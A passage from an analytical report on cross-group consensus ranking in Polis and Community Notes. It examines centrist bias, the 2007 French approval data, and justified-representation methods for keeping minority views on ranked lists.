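Ending the subsidy ranks first when there are two groups, each containing half of the middle, but halving the subsidy ranks first once the middle has its own group. The order also switches under the minimum rule. With two groups, ending the subsidy scores 0.74 and halving it scores 0.67, but with a separate middle group the scores are 0.10 and 0.60. A separate group gives these 40 residents close to a veto, even though 74 percent of the town wants to end the subsidy. The number of groups that Polis chooses could therefore determine whether the ranking favours the centre.

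Real voters produce patterns like this, although the one-line model rules them out. In that model, anything both flanks accept must lie between them, where people in the middle could accept it too. *What approval voting reveals about the preferences of French voters* used ballots from the 2012 presidential election to place the candidates on an axis, which matched the usual order from left to right. Many voters approved of candidates on both sides of that axis and none in between, and men did so markedly more often than women.

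### The centrist who came first and eleventh

Blair and colleagues also used the French ballots from their missing-vote tests to compare rankings with no votes missing. François Bayrou, the main centrist candidate in 2007, came first under two of the scores they tested but eleventh out of 12 under the Polis score. The table shows the five candidates who did best under the minimum rule averaged over many splits, with the names Blair and colleagues give.

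| Candidate in 2007 | Approval | Rank by pairwise disagreement | Rank by minimum rule, averaged over splits | Rank by Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayrou | 47% | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Royal | 41% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Laguiller | 43% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Besancenot | 22% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Voynet | 16% | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The name Laguiller is probably a labelling mistake. Arlette Laguiller was a Trotskyist who won 1.3 percent of the official vote. *Large experimental studies comparing 4 different voting systems in France 2007* reports on what appears to be the same experiment, with the same 2,836 ballots, and gives her an approval rate of 9.3 percent. Blair and colleagues' figures for the other four candidates are one to three points below the rates in that paper, so their 43 percent for Laguiller would fit Nicolas Sarkozy, the conservative who became president, who had 45.2 percent. The official report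 on the experiment, by the Centre d'analyse stratégique, a French government policy institute, also puts Sarkozy second in approvals, behind Bayrou and ahead of Royal. The Polis score therefore probably ranked a major right-wing candidate first, rather than a far-left outsider.

Bayrou's eleventh place doesn't depend on that label. He had the highest approval rate, and his supporters disagreed with one another more than those of the candidate with the highest Polis score. A score meant to reward wide support from people who otherwise disagree should have ranked him above that candidate on both counts.

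Blair and colleagues attribute the result to the grouping, though they don't publish each group's approval rates. The algorithm could, for example, put the 47 percent who approve of Bayrou in one group and the 53 percent who don't in another. His approval rates would then be 100 percent and zero, so their product would be zero, apart from the small constants. A minor candidate with 10 percent approval in each group would score 0.01 and rank above him.

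Such a grouping is quite likely when there are only 12 candidates. Bayrou's approvals, at 47 percent, divided the voters most evenly, and an even division tends to give a column of votes the most influence on the Polis map. His own supporters may therefore have helped to create the group boundary that counted against him. Averaging over many splits limits this problem, because the split between his supporters and everyone else is only one of 12.

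In 2002, the same method put Bayrou second out of 16, so it does not consistently disfavour centrists. None of the three scores put him first that year. Pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, the Socialist prime minister, who had 40 percent approval. The other two scores ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, a left-wing former minister who campaigned on national sovereignty. Chevènement had 30 percent approval, but his supporters were more varied than Jospin's.

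The 2007 result is probably an extreme case. A single statement influences the groups much less in a consultation with a hundred or more statements, and Blair and colleagues grouped the voters in one step, unlike Polis. The three scores gave similar rankings on three small datasets, from a poster competition with two groups of voters and a university's choice of tutorials. Even so, a convener who finds a moderate proposal at the top or bottom of a Polis list should regroup the participants before concluding anything about how the public sees the centre.

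### Which subjects win support on Community Notes

Community Notes offers evidence on a far larger scale, because X has used cross-viewpoint approval to accept or reject millions of notes. *Two Fault Lines* refitted the basic scoring model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes and used keywords to sort about a fifth of the notes into ten topics. For each topic, the table shows the notes' average distance from the neutral point of the main left-right axis and how many notes X published.

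| Topic | Average distance from neutral | Notes published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.25 | 22.2% |
| AI and technology | 0.28 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | 12.6% |
| Guns | 0.43 | 11.3% |
| Covid and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 0.48 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.40 | 6.3% |

X published 10.85 percent of all the notes in the dataset, but notes on scams were about four times as likely to be published as notes on immigration. This is mainly a preference for certain subjects. A warning about a fake giveaway has no political side, so calling it centrist would be misleading. The scams category also covers notes that only point out a doctored picture, because its keywords include "fake" and "hoax". Some of the gap may be justified if notes on immigration more often merely argue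 with someone's opinion.

In a consultation, statements about potholes could likewise outrank every statement about rents, including the moderate ones, and officials might conclude that residents care most about roads. Ranking statements within each topic would reduce this effect, but a person or a model would then have to assign the topics.

#### A second line of disagreement

*Two Fault Lines* also found a real counterpart to the town's dispute over facial recognition. X's model has a single viewpoint axis. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared it with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it matched left and right. Adding a second axis made predictions of unseen ratings about 6 percent more accurate, while a third barely improved them. *Two Fault Lines* interprets the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

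To check that the second axis didn't just reflect the topic, the researchers worked out raters' positions without any notes on Covid or Ukraine, then used these positions to predict ratings on both subjects. Including positions on the second axis reduced the typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.33 to 0.27 for Covid and from 0.35 to 0.28 for Ukraine. Shuffling these positions among the raters removed the gain.

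Agreement between left and right is often not enough for X to publish a note, because notes that both sides rate alike can still divide people on this second axis. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5 percent of those that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7 percent of those that divided them most.

The use of a single axis explains at most part of the gap. The notes that divided people on trust also had low helpfulness scores in the two-axis version, so X's current rule would still reject them, and some may be worse notes. The label "trust in institutions" is an interpretation, and regional or language differences may explain part of the axis. If X adopted two axes, it would have to choose whether a note needs support across both, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is looser. A convener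 faces the same choice when residents disagree about both housing and policing.

#### True notes that stay hidden

Some evidence supports the complaint that Community Notes hides accurate notes on contested subjects. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate on election misinformation, in which 74 percent of accurate corrections did not get enough agreement to be published.

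DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false claim, widely shared on X in June 2026, that candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a newly counted batch. Users wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared, because raters couldn't agree on facts that anyone could check. The claim helped convince people that the election was rigged.

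This failure comes from using agreement as a test of truth, not from a preference for the political centre. The number of votes in a batch is a matter of fact, so a note giving a figure halfway between the true one and the false one would still be wrong. Most consultation statements are demands, for which agreement is at least relevant, but residents also submit factual claims, such as how often a road floods. A low score shows that such a claim is contested, but the convener still has to check whether it is true.

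Requiring agreement may also help build trust. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, analysed more than a year of data in *The trust consensus paradox*. It found that people across the political spectrum seem to trust Community Notes, partly because the system is open and collaborative, but that the same features make it less effective on polarising subjects. A platform that published accurate notes over one side's objections would correct more falsehoods, but might lose that side's trust.

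### Whether the rule changes the people who use it

A ranking might also favour the centre by changing what people write and how they vote. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) looks for such a change on Community Notes. Until 28 February 2022, the platform accepted notes that a large majority of raters found helpful. It then switched to the bridging algorithm and announced the switch to contributors in a banner. The researchers compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

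The estimated positions of contributors and notes became less concentrated at two opposite ends. This also held for people active in both periods, so newcomers don't fully explain the change. A measure of how cleanly contributors divided into two hostile camps, where 1 is a perfect division, fell from 0.740 to 0.649. But the share of negative interactions rose from 0.320 to 0.390.

Contributors may have continued to disagree, but along more than one line. The map of who supported whom is consistent with this, since it changed from two large clusters to a greater number of smaller ones. If contributors had become more moderate, they would probably have rated one another more kindly. Bertani and colleagues suggest that hostility also grew because new contributors earn the right to write notes when their ratings match the eventual outcome, and finding a flaw in a bad note takes less work than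 confirming that a good one is right.

The study can't show that the algorithm caused these changes, because the platform and its user base were also growing. There is also no clear evidence that the notes improved. Ten outside evaluators gave 80 notes from the later period a higher average score than 80 from the earlier one (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance.

Any move towards agreement could also come from pressure to conform. *Two Fault Lines* cites an argument by Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026) that moderation by consensus puts pressure on raters with minority views to follow the majority. People might then vote for what they expect to win, and the ranking would overstate how much common ground exists. Since most Polis participants visit only once, this pressure should be weaker in an ordinary consultation than on a platform where raters with a good record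 gain new privileges.

### Whether favouring common ground is a bias

A defender of cross-group ranking can reply that a council that asks where residents agree has little reason to object when the answer leaves out their disagreements. *Community by Design* makes a similar argument about news. It calls for a clear distinction between "bridging content", meaning facts and shared values, and diverse, sometimes divisive opinion. Bridging content should form the core of the news, with a separate place for opinion. By the same reasoning, a council could publish a list of shared demands as long as it didn't present the list as the whole debate.

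*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* concludes from its four Polis datasets that bridging may depend more on finding concrete solutions both groups can endorse than on leaving room for different interpretations. Such a solution can be at one end of an issue, like the ban on facial recognition.

Other ways of counting votes have leans of their own. The Centre d'analyse stratégique argues that French presidential elections, in which only the top two candidates reach the second round, tend to eliminate candidates who appeal to both sides. It gives an example with three candidates:

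| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | C | B | A |
| 39% | A | B | C |
| 21% | B | C | A |

B goes out in the first round with 21 percent, and C then beats A, even though 60 percent of voters prefer B to C and 61 percent prefer B to A. Similarly, Bayrou came third in the 2007 French presidential election, with 18.6 percent of the official vote. *Large experimental studies comparing 4 different voting systems in France 2007* counts at least 32 opinion polls from the weeks before the election that asked about a run-off between Bayrou and Sarkozy, and Bayrou led in all of them. A council that replaced cross-group scores with a count of first choices would replace a lean toward the centre with a lean against it. Using a model as the judge instead might not help, since language models can also side with centrist parties.

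Whether a lean counts as a bias depends on the standard, as it does for models. If the standard is overall approval, putting Bayrou first in 2007 was not biased, because he had the most approvals. But the ranking is biased by that standard in the town where 90 percent of residents are on the left, because it puts a statement with 70 percent support above one with 93 percent.

The more serious objection is that cross-group ranking makes the existing range of opinion the standard. In the one-line model, the winning position depends only on where the groups stand and what they will accept. If both groups move one step to the right, the winning position moves with them, whether or not they had good reason to move. A good demand that few people accept yet will rank low in every group, as will a bad idea, so the votes provide no way to distinguish the two.

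In the model, a group can also gain by becoming less willing to compromise. In the version where each group stands at a single point, suppose the right-hand group moves from 1 to 1.3. It now accepts nothing below 0.1, while the left-hand group still accepts everything up to 0.2. The range of winning positions shrinks from between −0.2 and 0.2 to between 0.1 and 0.2. The right-hand group would get the same result by staying at 1 and accepting only statements within 0.9 of its position. If the lowest position it accepts rises above 0.2, no statement wins both groups.

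If no statement wins agreement from both groups, a council that acts only on common ground will keep its present policy. That favours the policy's supporters, who may be a small minority with their own opinion group. If tenants want a rent cap, for example, landlords can keep the present rules by withholding their agreement. The ranking then leans towards the present policy, even when that policy is far from the centre.

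*Bridging Systems* leaves open how to recognise when bridging is appropriate and how much weight to give it in different settings. Cross-group ranking seems appropriate when a council needs a starting point for negotiation, or when several sides have to live with the decision and could block it. It is a poor guide when one group's rights are at stake, because the group that benefits from denying those rights can keep the issue off the top of the list. The list's title also matters, because the ranking favours common ground. "What residents on both sides accept" is accurate, but "What residents want most" would misreport public opinion.

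## How to keep minority and divisive positions on the list

A council that lists only statements both sides accept won't see the main disagreements in its town. To see them, it needs a rule that reserves some places on the list for statements with one-sided support. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a consultation in which 51 percent of people agree with one set of statements and 49 percent with another. Ranking by a plain count of agreements would fill the top of the list with statements from the first set. Ranking by agreement across groups prevents that, but it can exclude people whose views have support only on their own side.

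### Ten residents and a list of three

Suppose two opinion groups, seven tenants (residents 1 to 7) and three homeowners (residents 8 to 10), vote on five statements, and the council will read only three of them.

| Statement | Residents who agree | Tenants | Homeowners | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the street lighting | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 43% | 100% | 0.43 |
| Repair the pavements | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 29% | 67% | 0.29 |
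| Put more benches in the park | 7, 8, 10 | 14% | 67% | 0.14 |
| Cap rents | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Cut the property tax | 8, 9, 10 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The minimum rule selects the lighting, the pavements and the benches. Residents 1 to 4 agree with none of these. They all want the rent cap, which has the most supporters of any statement but scores zero because no homeowner agrees with it. The tax cut, which every homeowner wants, is missing too, so the council would learn nothing from the list about the dispute that divides the town.

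### Justified representation

Political scientists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem in committee elections, where voters approve of as many candidates as they like. Statements can take the place of candidates, and agree votes the place of approvals. If n people vote and the list has k places, a group of n/k people is large enough to claim one place. A list satisfies justified representation if it meets this condition:

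for every group of at least n/k people who all agree with some statement, at least one member agrees with a statement on the list

In the example, n/k is 10/3, so a group needs at least four members. Residents 1 to 4 all agree with the rent cap but with no statement on the cross-group list, so that list fails.

A simple procedure produces a list that passes. Each step counts supporters only among the people who don't yet agree with anything on the list, and adds the statement with the most, provided it has at least n/k. When no statement has enough, the procedure fills the remaining places by score.

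1. The rent cap has seven supporters and the lighting has six, so the rent cap goes on the list.
2. Only residents 8 to 10 still agree with nothing on the list. Three people are too few to claim a place, so the first stage ends.
3. The two remaining places go to the statements with the highest cross-group scores, the lighting and the pavements.

The rent cap has replaced the benches, and every resident now agrees with something on the list.

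Justified representation only protects large groups from having nothing on the list. It doesn't guarantee a place for any particular divisive demand. If resident 4 had also agreed with the lighting, the original list would have passed, even though residents 1 to 3 would still have had nothing on it. The tax cut wouldn't be guaranteed a place even on a list of four. Three homeowners would then be a large enough group, but the lighting would already represent them.

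A bland statement can satisfy the guarantee by itself. If all ten residents agree that every family needs a safe home, listing that statement represents everyone, and the guarantee no longer requires the list to include the rent cap. Several statements in the real Polis data that Halpern and colleagues used had almost universal approval, so they removed every statement that more than 60 percent of participants approved of before testing their methods. A convener could do the same for a list of disagreements and publish the popular statements separately.

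The guarantee also counts only agree votes. In the earlier example, five farmers opposed a rural road closure that the other 90 people wanted. Their disagree votes would not earn them a place on the list. Someone would have to submit a statement such as "Keep the road open", and the list would need at least 19 places for five people out of 95 to claim one.

### A balanced version

Justified representation doesn't guarantee that a list is proportional. Suppose 80 of 100 residents support a rent cap, 20 oppose it, and the list has five places. A list with one statement for the cap and four against it would satisfy justified representation, because each group has a statement it supports. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) calls a list "highly misleading" if it gives two opinions equal space when one is much more common than the other.

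The original *Generative Social Choice* introduced balanced justified representation to prevent this. It matches each person with one statement on the list, so that every statement has n/k people, rounded up or down. The list passes if there is a matching for which no group meets all three of these conditions:

- The group has at least n/k members.
- Every member rates some statement that is not on the list at t or higher.
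- Every member rates their own matched statement below t.

The level t can be any point on the rating scale. When votes record only agreement, a list fails the test if some group of n/k people all agree with an unlisted statement and none of them agrees with the statement they were matched to. Any list that passes this test also satisfies ordinary justified representation.

In the town of 100, each statement is matched to 20 people. If only one statement supports the cap, 60 of the cap's supporters are matched to statements they reject. The list fails if those 60 all agree with another statement that supports the cap. With enough such statements to choose from, only a list with four statements for the cap and one against passes, so balance can protect a majority as well as a minority.

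A balanced procedure divides the ten residents into groups of four, three and three, one group for each place on the list. For each place, it picks the statement with the most supporters among the unmatched residents. It then matches that statement to the supporters who have the fewest other statements they could be matched to.

| Round | Statement chosen | Supporters without a match | Residents matched |
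|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cap rents | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | Improve the street lighting | 6 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | Cut the property tax | 3 | 8, 9, 10 |

This list contains each side's main demand and the statement with the widest support across the sides. It is probably the most useful of the three lists for a council that wants to understand the town. But the guarantee does not require the tax cut to be on the list, even though the procedure selected it. The earlier list of rent cap, lighting and pavements also passes the balanced test, with residents 5, 6 and 8 matched to the pavements and residents 7, 9 and 10 to the lighting.

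*Generative Social Choice* tested a balanced procedure on opinions about abortion policy. GPT-4o used the answers of 100 US residents to write a list of five statements and to predict how the residents would rate them. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and equal numbers of people were matched to each one. In this second sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels, and only one chose a level below "well".

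This is an encouraging result on a divisive subject, but each statement described a whole position on abortion. A Polis statement usually makes a single point, so a person's agreement with one is weaker evidence that the list represents them. For example, a tenant matched with a statement about street lighting may care far more about rents.

### What the guarantee costs

Giving a place to the rent cap lowers the list's total cross-group score. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* measures this loss as a price:

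price = highest total score without the guarantee / highest total score with it

For the ten residents, the lowest rates add up to 0.86 on the cross-group list and 0.71 on the list that satisfies justified representation, so the first total is about 1.2 times the second. The balanced list's total is 0.43, because neither the rent cap nor the tax cut adds anything.

In the worst case, the best score possible without the minimum rule is k times the best score possible with it, where k is the number of places, so a list of ten could lose nine-tenths of its score. The loss is much smaller if people fall into a few groups that each agree on something. With g such groups, the ratio is at most k / (k − g). For ten places and two groups, that is 1.25, a loss of at most one-fifth, because two statements are enough to represent everyone and the other eight places can go to the highest-scoring statements.

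The researchers tested the guarantee on answers to ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble. The answers came from Remesh sessions with about 300 Americans each. For each question, the researchers used each of three scores to select eight answers, first without the guarantee and then with it.

| Score | People who agree with nothing on the list, without the guarantee | With the guarantee | Lists that already passed | Average price |
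|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agreements | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 | 1.05 |
| Lowest rate among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 | 1.06 |
| Jigsaw's text classifiers | 5% | 2% | 10 of 10 | 1.12 |

The last price is the average of the ten individual figures. The paper's main text gives 1.18, which appears to be a mistake.

Half of the cross-group lists left out a group large enough to be entitled to a place. On the question of what makes a protest appropriate, 28 percent of participants agreed with nothing on the list, and guaranteeing such groups a place reduced this to 9 percent. The guarantee lowered the lists' cross-group score by a factor of 1.06, so they kept about 94 percent of it. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, at least for questions like these.

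The loss was small partly because the guarantee required so little. The first stage never filled more than two of the eight places, so at least six still went to the highest-scoring statements. The statements it picks need not be divisive, since the procedure selects for broad support among the people left out. On how to limit inappropriate protests, one of its two picks was "Crowd control; dialogue", which is not clearly a minority position. The other called for body searches, metal detectors and a strong police presence.

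The text classifiers did surprisingly well, given that they don't use votes. They chose longer and more substantial answers, which may appeal to more people. But Remesh had predicted most of the votes, and the researchers note that its predictions might favour longer texts. If so, the classifiers' lists would look more representative than they were.

### No method wins on every measure

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compared a wider range of methods on six of the protest questions. One counted agreements, another applied the minimum rule across political groups, and a third was designed to spread its choices across the whole range of opinion. A fourth used justified representation, and a fifth used its balanced form. The paper also introduced a sixth method, DiverseBJR, which adds a preference for dissimilar statements to the balanced procedure.

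The distance between two statements is the share of participants who voted differently on them. If 30 of 100 people agree with only one of the two statements, the distance is 0.30. Lists varied in length, and the differences were clearest on two controversial questions, where more than 20 percent of participants agreed with none of five randomly chosen answers.

| Measure | Which methods did best | How the others compared |
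|---|---|---|
| Share of people who agree with nothing on the list | The three representation methods on short lists, with DiverseBJR usually ahead at two or three places | The minimum rule beat counting agreements, which did no better than random choice |
| The same share in the median political group | The three representation methods on short lists | The spreading method sometimes overtook the two simpler ones on longer lists |
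| Consensus: the highest minimum-rule score on the list | The minimum rule | The representation methods usually came close to counting agreements |
| Coverage: the distance from the worst-covered statement to the nearest one on the list | The spreading method | Counting agreements was worst at most lengths |
| Redundancy: the share of the list that repeats other statements on it | The spreading method | DiverseBJR came second on short lists |

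Some of these wins follow from the methods' design. The minimum rule must win on consensus because it maximises the score used to measure consensus, and the spreading method directly reduces the coverage distance. The minimum rule also did fairly well on representation, which is more informative. It still trailed the methods that guarantee representation, so a convener has to decide whether finding common ground or leaving fewer people out matters more.

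DiverseBJR's advantage over the plain balanced procedure may not come from avoiding repeats. In the main experiments, it treated two statements as near neighbours unless more than 80 percent of participants voted differently on them. Only about half of participants would vote differently on two unrelated statements that each have 50 percent support, so almost any pair would count as neighbours. The advantage was still consistent across other settings.

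The paper's definition of the balanced guarantee is also stricter than the original. It requires every statement with n/k supporters to be matched with one of them, and therefore to be on the list. This is impossible if more than k statements have that much support, because the list has only k places. The procedure the researchers ran is more practical and matches supporters to statements in equal shares.

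Repeating the tests on 174 groups of five people from the Habermas Machine study, in which everyone had voted on every statement, gave similar results, except that counting agreements represented the most people when the list had only one place. This happened because, with one place, n/k is the whole group, so the representation methods choose at random unless everyone agrees with the same statement. A convener should fill leftover places by score rather than at random.

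The researchers also asked GPT-4.1-mini to choose representative statements by reading them. It sometimes returned fewer than they asked for, which made its results hard to compare, and it did worse than most other methods at most list lengths. That model is small and now outdated, so its performance is weak evidence of what current models could do.

### When most votes are missing

These procedures require data on who agrees with which statements, but Polis participants vote on only a fraction of them. Halpern and colleagues proved that deciding in advance which statements each person will see is impractical, because in the worst case the number of voters needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. They therefore designed a method that uses earlier votes to choose which statements to show next.

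Their method relies on proportional approval voting, which gives less credit for each additional statement a person supports. The first statement on the list that a person agrees with counts 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. For the ten residents, the cross-group list scores 9.3, the list with the rent cap, lighting and pavements scores 13.2, and the balanced list scores 13.0.

The best list by this measure meets a stronger guarantee, called extended justified representation. If a group is twice as large as n/k and its members agree on two statements, at least one member must agree with two statements on the list. The same rule applies to three statements when the group is three times as large as n/k, and so on. Finding the best list can take too long when there are many statements, so Halpern and colleagues start with any list and keep swapping statements as long as each swap improves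 the score enough.

They tested this on 13 Polis datasets, with lists of five, seven and ten statements. They first filled in the missing votes statistically so they could simulate votes on whichever statements participants were shown. Each simulated participant voted on 20 statements. In 83 percent of cases, the most efficient version of the method passed a test that is enough to prove the stronger guarantee. Counting agreements failed the test in 38 percent of cases, even with access to every vote. A list that fails the test may still meet the guarantee, so 38 percent is an upper limit on how often counting agreements fails to meet it.

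A second test combined votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative, and selected ten comments. When the researchers selected comments by number of approvals, about 60 percent of voters approved of seven or more, but about a quarter approved of at most one. Proportional selection with full access to the votes reduced these shares to about 40 percent and less than 10 percent. The majority approved of fewer of the selected comments, but more people approved of at least two.

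A consultation using the adaptive method would have to let it choose at least some of the statements participants see. Halpern and colleagues suggest either using both the method and Polis's existing lottery to choose each person's statements, or dividing participants between the two systems. They also suggest a deadline for new statements, because the guarantee doesn't cover late ones that too few people have voted on.

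### Separate lists for each group

Polis already shows divisive statements next to the shared ones, and finds them by comparing each opinion group's votes with everyone else's. Small and colleagues first estimate the chance that a member of group g casts vote v on a statement, with the same constants as in group-informed consensus:

P(g) = (members who cast vote v + 1) / (members who voted on the statement + 2)

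They make the same estimate for everyone outside the group and divide:

representativeness = P(g) / P(everyone outside g)

Polis then multiplies this ratio by a measure of how strongly the votes indicate a real difference, so ratios based on few votes get less weight. It looks first for statements that a group is unusually likely to agree with. If there are none, it uses statements that the group is unusually likely to reject.

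The estimated chance of agreeing with the rent cap is 8/9, or 0.89, for the seven tenants and 1/5, or 0.20, for the three homeowners, a ratio of 4.4. For the homeowners, the tax cut has a ratio of 7.2 and the lighting 1.8. Polis would therefore present the rent cap as characteristic of the tenants, the tax cut as characteristic of the homeowners, and the lighting as one of the shared statements.

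This shows the dispute without presenting either demand as common ground. It can also show what a group rejects, which justified representation can't do. But a minority needs its own opinion group first. If the algorithm puts the five farmers in a group with 40 suburban residents, that group's characteristic statements will probably be about suburban concerns. Justified representation doesn't depend on the opinion groups, so it can protect people who agree on an issue but belong to different groups.

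*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) compared the Polis approach with two alternatives in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. One alternative used a social-choice method that aimed to cover all perspectives. The other used a theory of argumentation to keep the statements within each perspective consistent. Participants judged how well each summary represented their own concerns, and the social-choice summary consistently did better than the Polis summary.

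This is direct evidence that such a guarantee can matter to people, as well as improve a mathematical score. However, Venkat compared whole summaries, so the trial doesn't show how a list ranked only by group-informed consensus would do. People may also feel well represented by a list that overstates how common their view is, which would give officials an inaccurate picture of public opinion.

### Whether these rules stay independent of a language model

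Justified representation, its balanced form and proportional approval voting use only votes, so they can keep a language model's slant out of the ranking as effectively as the minimum rule can. Even DiverseBJR measures the similarity of statements by their votes, not their wording.

Using predicted votes removes this protection. The studies that used Remesh data counted a prediction as agreement if its probability was above 50 percent. If a model gives each of 40 people a 51 percent chance of agreeing with a statement, the statement is counted as representing all 40, although only about 20 would probably agree. If the model makes this error mostly with conservatives, their own statements are no longer guaranteed a place on the list. Only real votes should therefore count towards the guarantee.

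A model that merges similar statements can also affect which positions make the list. If 100 people support a rent cap but each sees only one or two of ten versions of it, their votes will be split, and each version may have too few recorded supporters to make the list. Merging the ten versions would help, as long as the model doesn't also merge demands that differ.

The convener should print the chosen statements in their original words, because *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that model-written summaries can underrepresent minority views.

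### Views that never reach the vote

A selection rule can only choose from the statements people submitted. Gelauff notes that conveners decide whom to invite. If tenants never hear about the consultation, the rent cap may not be among the statements, and the list will satisfy every guarantee without it.

Participants can add a missing statement only if they notice it is missing. Halfway through the voting, a convener could ask each opinion group which of its concerns nobody has raised yet. Before voting opens, the convener could also put this question to organisations that work with people who rarely take part.

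The guarantees also depend on a group's share of the participants, not its share of the population. In the earlier example of one-sided turnout, right-wing residents made up half the town but only 30 of 1,000 participants. The list would need at least 34 places before the guarantees entitled them to one.

Even with good turnout, some minorities will be too small to claim a place on the list. Bowling Green's consultation had 7,890 participants, so a group would need 789 members to claim a place on a list of ten, or 158 on a list of 50. A demand from 40 wheelchair users could miss both lists, however urgent it was. Officials who have a legal or moral duty to hear such a group should look for its statements directly rather than rely on the ranking.
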